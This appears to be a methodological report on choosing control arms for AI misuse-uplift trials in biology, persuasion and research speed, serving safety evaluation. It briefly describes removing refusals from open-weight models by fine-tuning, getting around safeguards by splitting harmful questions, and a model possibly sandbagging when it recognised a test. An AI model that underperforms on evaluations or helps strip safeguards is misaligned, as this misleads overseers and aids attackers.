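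While the trial was running, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasters' median predictions, which appear below with the planners' assumptions.

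| | Internet arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly everyone overestimated what novices could do with the internet. The virologists overestimated it most, although there were only 17 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate, five successes out of 76, is about 3% to 14%, so the forecasters' 12.0% is compatible with the result but the planners' 18.8% is not. The forecasters made a larger error about the AI arm.

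The planning error came almost entirely from cloning and virus production, for which the assumed success rates were more than three times the observed rates. The assumed rate for cell culture was within three percentage points of the observed one, although Hong and colleagues describe novices' success at it as much higher than they had anticipated. The researchers had planned for 90% power to detect the effect they expected, but with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core sequence. They recommend larger pilots to estimate the control rate.

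Success with the internet alone was also concentrated in a few people. If success on each task had been independent of success on the others, only about 1% of the internet arm, or one person in 76, would have completed all three at the observed rates. Five people did, out of only nine who succeeded at virus production. An internet arm's results can therefore depend heavily on who is in it. On a reasoning test scaled to a population average of 100, the internet arm averaged about 115, and each 15 points went with roughly double the odds of success at cell culture. Less able novices would probably have made a weaker control.

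For cell culture, the internet was a strong control. In the internet arm, 55.3% of novices succeeded without a teacher at a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. The AI arm's success rate could therefore be at most 1.8 times as high, so the task could not have reached a 5x threshold. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by about day 31, while the internet arm took until about day 45. A five-week trial might well have shown a larger advantage for AI than the eight-week one did.

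Part of the internet arm's strength probably came from video. In exit surveys, participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This ranking slightly understates how helpful AI was, because the AI arm's votes were split between several companies' models, which that arm, taken together, used more often than any one website. Even so, the ranking suggests that a control arm with only text search would have been noticeably weaker. Hong and colleagues suggest that techniques such as judging the health of cells by eye are easier to learn from a demonstration than from written answers.

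The control rate also matters in itself, because the risk depends partly on how many novices can already succeed. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and it rose to 0.7% when forecasters imagined a repeat trial in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the internet arm succeeded. Righetti says that novices' ability had been a major point of disagreement, and that a baseline will make larger uplifts in later trials easier to interpret.

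### Smaller trials with easier tasks

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure common in biology. Five could use the internet, including research papers, suppliers' protocols and blogs, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers kept participants apart to model a lone attacker.

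One person in the internet arm and three in the AI arm finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet arm and four in the AI arm. Laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for two of the three and three of the four. These numbers are too small to conclude much from. Even if AI had made no difference, at least three of the four first-attempt finishers would have been in the AI arm by chance about one time in four.

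Participants in the control arm also had help from an expert when they got stuck, so that everyone could complete as much of the procedure as possible. The researchers therefore warn against treating the control arm's success as an accurate measure of what people can do with the internet alone. Calling a control arm "internet-only" can obscure this kind of help, which can matter more than any rule about which websites participants may use.

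Anthropic's eight-person laboratory trial in 2024 had a similar result. It found no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The tasks were also fairly basic, so AI had little room to help in either pilot.

The Los Alamos researchers concluded that very few or none of the controls should be able to complete a good test. Where such a task is hard to find, they suggest adding obstacles such as tighter time limits. The core sequence that Hong and colleagues set was too hard, with nine successes among 153 people. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend splitting a procedure into segments that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one, which would give the designer some tasks of middling difficulty where a difference between the arms could appear.

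### Attackers with more than a search engine

The main objection to an internet-only control is that real attackers would not limit themselves to internet search. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the Active Site trial, points out that a would-be attacker could post questions on Reddit, email professors with a plausible cover story and use every other tool available. The post proposes giving both arms all the realistic tools and adding AI to one of them.

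That design would measure what AI adds for someone who can already ask other people for help. Uplift could be lower than against an internet-only control if strangers can answer the questions a novice would otherwise put to a chatbot. It could be higher if AI helps the novice work out what to ask and understand the replies. The read-only rule would lead to an overestimate of uplift in the first case and an underestimate in the second.

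Another problem with the proposal is that participants would contact people who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, perhaps under false pretences. Those people might also paste the question into a chatbot and send back the answer, which would bring AI into the control arm without anyone noticing.

A lone novice, though, may have little more than a search engine. People with no scientific background know few experts, and someone planning an attack has good reason not to ask one because a strange question can arouse suspicion and leaves a record. Read-only web access is a fair approximation of this person's resources, and letting participants email professors would make the control arm stronger than it should be.

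The post's author also doubts that lone novices are the right people to study. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and a senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. One commenter replied that if one person in a million would want to kill millions, the United States has about 300 such people, but only 0.2 among its 200,000 biology PhDs, so an expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose equal risk. The author answered that experts will benefit from AI sooner, so a trial with novices gives a late warning. The commenter's rough calculation assumes that the intent to kill millions is equally common in both groups, which nobody has established, but it is a reason to keep testing novices even if experts are individually more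 dangerous.

The internet arm at Active Site also had an advantage over a lone novice, because it had a working laboratory and a stock of materials. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out the work of acquiring them. The 6.6% therefore describes how able beginners performed in a supplied laboratory with AI-free web access, no one to ask and 156 hours available. It does not estimate how many people with a search engine could build a virus.

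## Specialist literature and expert help as the control arm

Some attackers have more than a search engine. A graduate student can use a university library, and a small group may include or hire a specialist. To represent these attackers, a designer can give the control arm specialist literature or an expert to consult. Comparing these controls with an AI arm shows whether AI can replace a library or an experienced colleague. Neither control has AI, so both comparisons measure total uplift, but against a stronger alternative than the web.

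Some company thresholds require a control arm with specialist literature or expert help. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns whether a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist, and a trial whose controls have only a search engine can't settle that. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many thresholds that refer to expert-level work also leave unclear whether the human expert has AI. Letting advisers consult a chatbot would change the control condition.

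### Giving the control arm a library

Participants in an internet-only arm already have open-access papers and textbooks. A designer can add subscription journals, a reading list, or both. Journal access alone may do little for novices, who don't know which of several thousand papers to open. A reading list can help much more, because someone who knows the field has already chosen the papers. Chatbots are also good at finding the right source, so a reading list removes part of the AI's advantage.

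*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which this probably happened on one task. The trial compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Controls could search the web with AI summaries switched off. The AI arm could also choose among leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

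Ten of the 57 novices had backgrounds in fields such as English, psychology and film. They worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between the two conditions from task to task, so each served as their own control. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one arm, and most attempted a single coding or long-form task.

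Average accuracy was about 5% for the controls and just over 17% for novices with AI, or roughly 3.5 times as high. The reported figure of 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) appears to be an odds ratio, since the interval is for an odds ratio and the accuracy rates give a lower multiple. Either figure is a large uplift, and the AI arm did better on seven of the eight sets.

The exception was a long virology planning task, on which the controls averaged 0.582 out of 1 and the AI arm 0.534. Zhang and colleagues had given both arms the key published paper and two hours to study it. They believe this turned a literature search into an exercise in interpreting a paper, and so probably shrank the uplift. Scale AI, which ran the study with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gives the same explanation in its summary. AI models that attempted the task alone, without the paper, consistently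 found the relevant literature, which supports this explanation because they could probably have found it for the novices too.

The result has other possible explanations. Only 15 people attempted the task, and the researchers had accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, so they had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for one part. Nobody attempted the task without the paper, so the study can't show how much the paper helped. But a control score of 0.582 means the AI arm could not have scored more than about 1.7 times as high.

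Whether to give the control group a specialist paper depends on the threat actor being modeled. A student in the field would know of the paper or find it within an hour, so leaving it out would make the control too weak. Someone with no background might never find it, and providing it would hide the help they would most want from a chatbot. A designer unsure which person to model can pilot the control condition with and without the paper and measure how much the scores change.

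### Expert scores as a yardstick

Zhang and colleagues also had expert scores for four of their benchmarks, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The table shows the scores on two of those three and on the one where the experts scored higher.

| Benchmark | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.277 | 0.222 | 1.25x |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.310 | 1.33x |
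| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.78x |

On the virology test, novices with only the web scored 0.051, less than a quarter of the expert score. AI raised novices' scores to somewhat above the expert score.

These experts answered the questions themselves, and the researchers used their scores as a benchmark for the novices. They were not a control arm, because nobody consulted them. The benchmark shows whether a novice with AI can match a specialist's own performance, whereas an expert-consultation arm would show whether a novice with AI does as well as a novice who can ask a specialist. The answers can differ because an expert may solve a problem easily but explain it badly, or may spot at once why a novice's attempt failed.

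The experts also worked under different rules. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues, whereas novices had up to 90 minutes. The gap between the scores therefore reflects the novices' extra time as well as their AI. With the same 90 minutes, the experts might have outscored the novices on some of the three tests they lost. The ban on asking colleagues also removed a resource that specialists use every day. The study found that novices with AI outscored experts who were working alone and with less time, which is still remarkable for people with degrees in English and film. However, only ten novices produced those scores, and some participants in the study had experience testing language models.

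*STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks evaluators who compare a model with human experts to report how much time and which resources those experts had. If the experts had too little of either, the expert baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is.

*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, shows how much effort a strong human comparison group can take. Its designers recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same time limit, computing budget and AI model to write their code. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

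The expert score on each task was the highest of these attempts, which sets the baseline above a typical expert's score. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts averages about 0.56 standard deviations above the typical expert, and the best of five about 1.16. A company could thus make the same model look less impressive by hiring more experts. The best score is reasonable for judging whether AI has overtaken specialists in general, but a group of attackers that recruits one specialist will probably get a typical one.

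### Know-how that passes from person to person

A reading list can't teach tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that specialists acquire through experience and find hard to put into words. If tacit knowledge determines who succeeds in a laboratory, the most important comparison for AI is with a mentor.

Much of the evidence comes from the history of state weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons*, conducted an oral history of the American and Soviet programmes. In an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that the barrier to making biological weapons is knowledge that is hard to transfer. In her view, analysts wrongly carried over their reasoning from nuclear weapons, where materials and technology are hard to get, and concluded that biological weapons must be easy to make because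 the equipment has civilian uses and is sold commercially. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* applies the same reasoning about knowledge to AI, arguing that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors and could not learn them by reading the whole internet.

Tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than it was in the Soviet period. Revill and Jefferson, who study its role in weapons programmes, argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded the barrier. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues rated online video above every other resource, and video can show some of what a written protocol leaves out.

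In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio argue that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty, and they estimate how long each takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
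| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement, at the bottom of the table, is a real barrier for novices, but they claim that basic skills are not a barrier and that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on inexperience to keep people from causing harm. As evidence, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM biological engineering competition each year.

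These figures show that the skills are common, but most of those students had teachers, so the figures are weak evidence on the disputed point of whether people can learn without a mentor. Amateurs who teach themselves at home are better evidence, though they are unusually keen. Hong and colleagues provide the best test, because their novices worked "independently and without human guidance". With only the web, more than half succeeded at cell culture, but fewer than one in five managed molecular cloning or virus production. The claim that novices can learn basic skills by themselves therefore holds for cell culture but looks doubtful for the other two core tasks.

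Missing hand skills and poor choices of materials both contributed to those failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND of notebooks and chatbot transcripts from the AI arm. Before starting the practical part of the cloning task, participants had to choose the right materials and method from a set of options. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 people used a workable combination in their last attempt.

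Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of the 56 who seemed to have a sound plan but 41% of the 29 who actually had one. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as an upper estimate of success at the practical stage, because those who planned badly might have failed there anyway. They also found that the AI models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

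A mentor who never entered the laboratory could have corrected many of those plans in a few minutes, so the designer has to decide whether the mentor should help remotely or in person. A specialist who answers by text or telephone, like a text chatbot, can convey only what can be put into words. One who stands beside the novice can also demonstrate a technique and notice mistakes that the novice has not thought to mention. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) raises the question of whether AI lowers the barrier of tacit knowledge or only makes the explicit part easier. A remote mentor is the right control for studying the explicit part, but studying the whole barrier calls for a mentor at the bench.

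Specialists also differ in how well they can describe what they do. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) tested how written know-how affects people learning to respond as tutors. All participants saw the same three example conversations. Of these, 87 also received guidance that experts had put into words, 270 (in three groups) received guidance that a language model had put into words, and 99 received no guidance. The paper concludes that the model explained the experts' know-how better than the experts did. If this also holds in laboratories, a specialist's written advice will understate what the specialist knows, and the AI's advantage over a control arm given that advice will look larger than it would against the same specialist in person.

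### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Research on political persuasion has a much better-developed human comparison than biology. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned members of the public to a text conversation with an AI model or a human persuader. Another group had a non-political chat with an AI model. In the first three of the four studies, the persuader tried to change the person's opinion on a British policy question. The human and AI persuaders had the same task, audience and outcome measure, so the humans formed a proper comparison arm.

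The experiments tested AI as a replacement for human persuaders. None of the humans used AI during the conversations, so the results don't show how much AI would have helped them. The table lists each group's pay, preparation, and effect on opinion relative to the non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Pay per hour | Paid research | Practice | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | £12 | None | None | 4.7 points |
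| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | £24 | None | 3 hours | 7.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | None | None | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8 hours | 1.5 hours | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | £30 | 16 hours | 7 hours | 9.7 points |

The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points, more than any human group. They beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite debaters, who included four world champions, by 4.6. A study with only ordinary people as the control arm would have made the AI's advantage look nearly twice as large as one with only elite debaters.

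Credentials and fees were a poor guide to who would make the strongest control. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned nearly six times as much per hour as the tournament performers, but persuaded people no better. They had no paid research time or practice, and text may not have suited them. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion may work differently in speech or face to face. When they surveyed people again months later, the effects of both human and AI persuasion had shrunk, but AI still led by 1.5 points.

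Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them raised their effect by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, whereas the AI wrote nearly 300 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

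Both comparisons are fair. The one with the slowed AI measures how good its messages are compared with an expert's of similar length, while the one with the unrestricted AI measures what happens when someone actually uses it. A safety team would normally want the unrestricted version, because an attacker has no reason to slow the model down.

The fourth study measured donations. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the non-political chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Without the non-political chat group, the researchers would have known that the AI raised 14.7 pence more than the canvassers, but not how much either had added, so they could not have described the AI as more than three times as effective.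 That ratio is much less precise than the difference because the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

### Building a mentor arm

No published trial of biological or cyber misuse appears to have a mentor arm. The Los Alamos pilot came closest, since an expert helped control participants who got stuck, but the purpose was to let everyone finish, not to test expert help as an alternative to AI. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues had given controls access to human experts, though not necessarily in misuse studies.

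Finding suitable experts is probably harder than paying them. Even at the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour, the 608 hours needed to give everyone in the Active Site control arm a weekly hour with an expert would cost about £85,000, which is small compared with the trial's total cost. Righetti warns in his post for METR that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices. The mentors would also have to keep the same hours as the participants for weeks.

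Mentors also differ in skill, so participants who share a mentor tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose 50 participants share five mentors, ten to each, and the correlation between outcomes under the same mentor is 0.1. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, so the 50 participants provide about as much information as 26 independent ones. With 25 mentors for two people each, the divisor is 1.1 and the effective sample is about 45. Hiring many mentors for a few hours each is therefore better than hiring a few for many hours, though it takes more recruiting. Hackenburg and colleagues had a similar problem because each persuader held many conversations, and their statistical model allowed for differences between persuaders.

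The trial also needs rules about what mentors may say. A mentor might reveal hazardous information, but one who must avoid whole subjects gives less help than a mentor an attacker would find, which weakens the control. Harmless stand-in tasks, like those at Active Site, largely avoid this problem because the mentor can speak freely. The designer should still write down whether mentors may volunteer advice or only answer questions, whether they may demonstrate, and whether they may use AI. Session recordings would show whether mentors followed the rules.

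Rules that protect the comparison can weaken the human arm. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could paste in AI-written text. They acknowledge that this may have slowed persuaders who would otherwise have used prepared answers. A ban on mentors looking things up on a computer would have the same drawback.

The number of hours a mentor is available matters at least as much as the mentor's quality. A chatbot is available whenever a novice gets stuck, whereas a mentor who visits once a week may arrive six days after the mistake. If the AI arm does better, the reason may be availability rather than better advice. That is still a useful result about an attacker who knows a specialist slightly. For a group that includes a specialist, the mentor should be present throughout. At one mentor for every ten people, the Active Site control arm would then have needed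 about 1,250 hours of mentoring. Any published result should state how many hours of help were offered and how many each participant used.

Finally, the designer has to decide how close the AI arm must come to the mentor arm before the AI counts as a replacement. A non-significant difference does not show that the AI can replace the mentor. If 40 of 100 people succeed with a mentor and 38 of 100 with AI, the difference is −2 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to +11. If a shortfall of more than 10 points would mean that the AI is no substitute, this trial shows neither that the AI is a substitute nor that it isn't, so a company that must rule out replacement could not rely on it. The slowed AI in the persuasion study comes much closer to demonstrating parity, because its interval excludes any gap larger than 1.7 points, but that took more than a thousand conversations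 on each side.

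## Earlier and open-weight models as the control arm

A control arm with an existing AI model represents people who can already use a chatbot, even if they have no library or mentor. Comparing it with an arm that has a new model measures the new model's marginal uplift. This design suits trials about attackers who can already use a capable model, and decisions about releasing another model into a market that already has several. In both cases, if the control arm had only a search engine, the measured uplift would include help that people could already get from existing models. Deciding whether a model is dangerous in itself still requires a fixed past baseline.

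Researchers may also struggle to recruit people for an arm without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that more software developers were declining to join a METR trial because they did not want to work without AI. Some of them might join if the control arm used an older model.

### Which model to give the control group

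Both arms should have the same web access, instructions and time, and ideally participants should not know which model they have. The designer then has to choose a model for the control arm and decide whether that model should refuse dangerous requests.

| Control model | What the result can show | Refusals in the control |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | Whether the new model helps more than the one it replaces | Same setting as in the AI arm |
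| The best open-weight model | What a release adds to help that nobody can withdraw | Off |
| The best public model from any company | What a release adds to all the help now available | On, with a second arm without them if money allows |

The developer's previous model is the natural control when a company wants to replace it with a new one. If novices do no better with the new model, safeguards that were strong enough for the old one should be strong enough for the new one, provided they work equally well on both. The trial can't show that the old safeguards were strong enough, or how much the release adds for attackers in general, who may already prefer a rival's model.

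Researchers should set refusals the same way in both arms. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with the old model when its refusals are off, and 10% when they are on. For the new model, the figures are 30% and 12%. The uplift is 1.5x with refusals off in both arms and 1.2x with refusals on. The first figure compares what the models can do, and the second compares the products as sold. A company that tested the new product against the old model without refusals would get 0.6x and could claim that its new model made novices less likely to succeed.

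The best open-weight model is the right control for estimating what a release adds to the help attackers already have, because companies and regulators can't take that model away from them. If the new model clearly gives no uplift over this control, withholding the new model would do little to stop the kind of attacker the participants represent. Researchers should remove the control's refusals because attackers can. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss extra training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. A novice might not be able to do this, but could use the "uncensored" versions of many open models that other people have published.

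To represent an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, Wallace and colleagues also gave gpt-oss further training in biology and hacking. They then tested the models without human participants. In biology, the specially trained gpt-oss was generally more capable than three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. But those models had not received the same training, and the researchers acknowledge that this understated what they could do. The mismatch makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model. Training only the control models would produce the opposite error.

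If executives want to know how much one more release would add to what attackers can already get, the right control is the best public model from any developer. No model leads on every task, so the designer can let the control group choose among several, as Hong and colleagues did for their AI arm. The result holds only while those models remain available with the same safeguards.

The control model should normally keep its refusals, because attackers meet them too, and participants should be free to look for ways around them. A participant with one afternoon will probably give up sooner than an attacker with several months, so this control will somewhat understate what attackers can get from the model. Removing the refusals shows the most an attacker could extract. Wallace and colleagues did this with o3, a closed OpenAI model, to represent attackers who trick a model into answering or split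 a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. Few attackers would get that much out of it, so a small gain over such a control is weak evidence that a release adds little. Running the control with and without refusals gives a high and a low estimate of the uplift.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The strength of an open-weight control depends on how close open models are to the best closed ones, and the gap varies by task. In September 2026, Ruby on Rails (2026), a project that maintains web development software, published the scores of 17 models on a coding benchmark. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 90%, while the two leading closed models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, scored 92%. Each model attempted each task only three times, so a two-point gap could easily be chance. A small gap in web programming also may not carry over to biology.

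On OpenAI's biology tests in August 2025, a specially trained version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one benchmark and did worse on the others. OpenAI had launched o3 about four months earlier. This suggests that open-weight models lag closed ones by some months, although the comparison covers only two models from one company and is more than a year old.

Open models have also outscored specialists on written questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scores of 13 open models on a written test about laboratory work with human pathogens. All scored between 48% and 61%, against a reference score of 31% for expert biologists. A control arm with one of these models therefore has access to a great deal of specialist knowledge, although novices may not be able to use it.

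### Misuse trials with a model as the control

Few published misuse trials use a model as the control, but Reflection AI ran one in 2026, before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model. The company wanted to know whether Beam would help a novice attacker more than Kimi K3 already could. It recruited people with no degree in science or engineering and gave them five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biological project. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, under aliases that hid which model was which. They had to rely on the model alone, without web search. An expert scored each plan on 14 weighted criteria, and plans also earned credit for getting further through the sequence of stages.

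| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Participants who scored above zero | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Highest score | About 4 | 56 |

Most of the difference came from one participant, who scored 56. Without that score, the Kimi K3 mean would be about 1.1. Reflection AI describes the result as a slight safety advantage for Beam, notes that it is not statistically significant, and concludes only that neither model gives novices material help.

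Even that conclusion is too strong for a trial of 20 people. The trial had no arm without AI, but scores can't fall below zero, so a model's uplift over no AI can't exceed the score that people reach with the model. Near-zero scores therefore limit the uplift, but only loosely with ten people per arm. If two of ten score above zero, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such novices who would do so runs from about 3% to 56%.

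Refusals may also explain Beam's lower scores. Reflection AI does not mention removing them from either model. On 398 high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6% and Kimi K3 at most 35.9%, although the two scored almost the same on the pathogen test (61% and 60%). If both models kept their refusals during the trial, Beam may have helped less because it refused more. Anyone who downloads Beam can train it not to refuse, so a trial meant to inform the release of an open-weight model should remove refusals from the models in both arms.

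A trial can also estimate marginal uplift by testing two models against a shared control. Anthropic's 2025 trial of bioweapons planning found 2.5x uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.7x for Claude Sonnet 4, and dividing the two gives about 1.5x for Opus 4 over Sonnet 4. Anthropic released those models together, so neither is the other's predecessor, but a company could include its previous model as an arm. The shared control cancels out in the division, so only the two AI arms contribute sampling error.

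Running the older model and the new one in the same trial is better than comparing the new result with last year's published one, because the participants, scoring or tasks may have changed in the meantime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that uplift does not rise steadily across generations of models. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, shows a dip, possibly because the model recognised the trial as a test and performed below its ability. Using the same trial removes differences in participants and scoring, but it does not prevent this kind of underperformance. If the older model underperforms, the new one will look more helpful than it is, and if the new model underperforms, it will look less helpful.

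Most trials also ask people to start from nothing, whereas an attacker who has used last year's model for months will already have a plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes an Amazon study that separates these cases. One group wrote a plan with a search engine on the first day and revised it with a model on the second, which gives an estimate of "revisionist" uplift. This estimate includes the benefit of the extra day, because no group revised its plans without the model. A designer could adapt the study by giving participants the old model on the first day and the new one on the second. Some participants would have to keep the old model on both days, because plans may improve with a second day's work whatever the tool.

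### METR's pilot on research speed

The best-documented experiment that randomly assigned participants to an older or a newer model was on AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster.

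People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

Speed-up suits a strong control because it has no ceiling. METR's method also works when people never finish, because it compares the time taken to reach a given level of performance. A similar calculation for cell culture in the trial by Hong and colleagues gives a speed-up of roughly 1.5x.

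The speed-up depends on the score at which researchers compare the groups, however, especially if the control group has stopped improving. Suppose the old-model group scores 50 after five hours and only 52 after eight, while the new-model group reaches 50 after four hours and 52 after 4.4. The speed-up is 1.25x at a score of 50 and 1.8x at a score of 52. Researchers should therefore show each group's full curve of scores over time, or choose the comparison score before the trial starts.

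Fixing the task and counting human hours also deals with a weakness in METR's earlier research, in which Becker and colleagues found their time records unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. When everyone has the same task and the same budget of human time, researchers can compare results without working out which task each minute belonged to.

The 1.8x is a gain over Opus 4.6, not over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5x as fast as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7x as fast as unaided. The figure also comes from a single task whose result is easy to measure, and much research is harder to score. METR presents the pilot as a trial of the method, in a series of notes that it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its main research.

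The pilot measured research speed, not misuse. It had no novices attempting tasks beyond their training and no dangerous requests for a model to refuse. A safety team could use the same design with novices and a harmless stand-in task, but would need to run a new trial to learn anything about attackers.

### The marginal-risk argument for open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) argues for judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. This definition covers both total and marginal uplift as used here. In one of the paper's examples, an open model gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, which is alarming by itself but much less so if the same information is already on the internet.

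Their framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the attacker, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. An uplift trial can supply evidence only for the fourth step, what open models add. Even a large uplift might add little risk if defenders can easily adapt, and a small one might add a lot if existing defences are failing.

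Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two cases themselves, and judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in creating sexual images of people without their consent. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024. Such judgements can go out of date quickly, as OpenAI's August 2026 warning about the hacking abilities of Astra shows, although Astra is not an open model.

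Evidence on the marginal risk of open models has accumulated slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that most research did not evaluate this risk. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described it as unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models would pose compared with closed ones.

Kapoor and colleagues also suggest comparing an open release with a more restricted release of the same model. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights could give the control group the hosted version, with its refusals and other safeguards, and give the AI arm a version without them. The difference between the groups' results would estimate how much publishing the weights helps a single attacker. It might be small, because people can often get round the safeguards on hosted models, and Kapoor and colleagues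 warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

They accept that their framework can't settle a release decision alone. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits or to account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Whether earlier releases should lower the bar

When the control arm uses an existing model, earlier releases set the standard for later ones. If a company carelessly released a dangerous model last year, this year's control arm is stronger, so the company's next model shows less uplift. A rival's careless release has the same effect. One objection to this design is that a company should not face a more lenient test because it made the world more dangerous.

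The reply is that the comparison is accurate whoever is to blame, since withholding one model doesn't remove the others. This is strongest for open-weight models and weakest for a company's own hosted model. The company can restrict or withdraw its previous model, so it can't treat that model's availability as fixed. It may still use the previous model as the control to learn whether the new one is more capable. But if the previous model is dangerous, a finding of no extra uplift is a reason to protect both.

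OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* includes a marginal-risk clause for cases where another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI rigorously confirms that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

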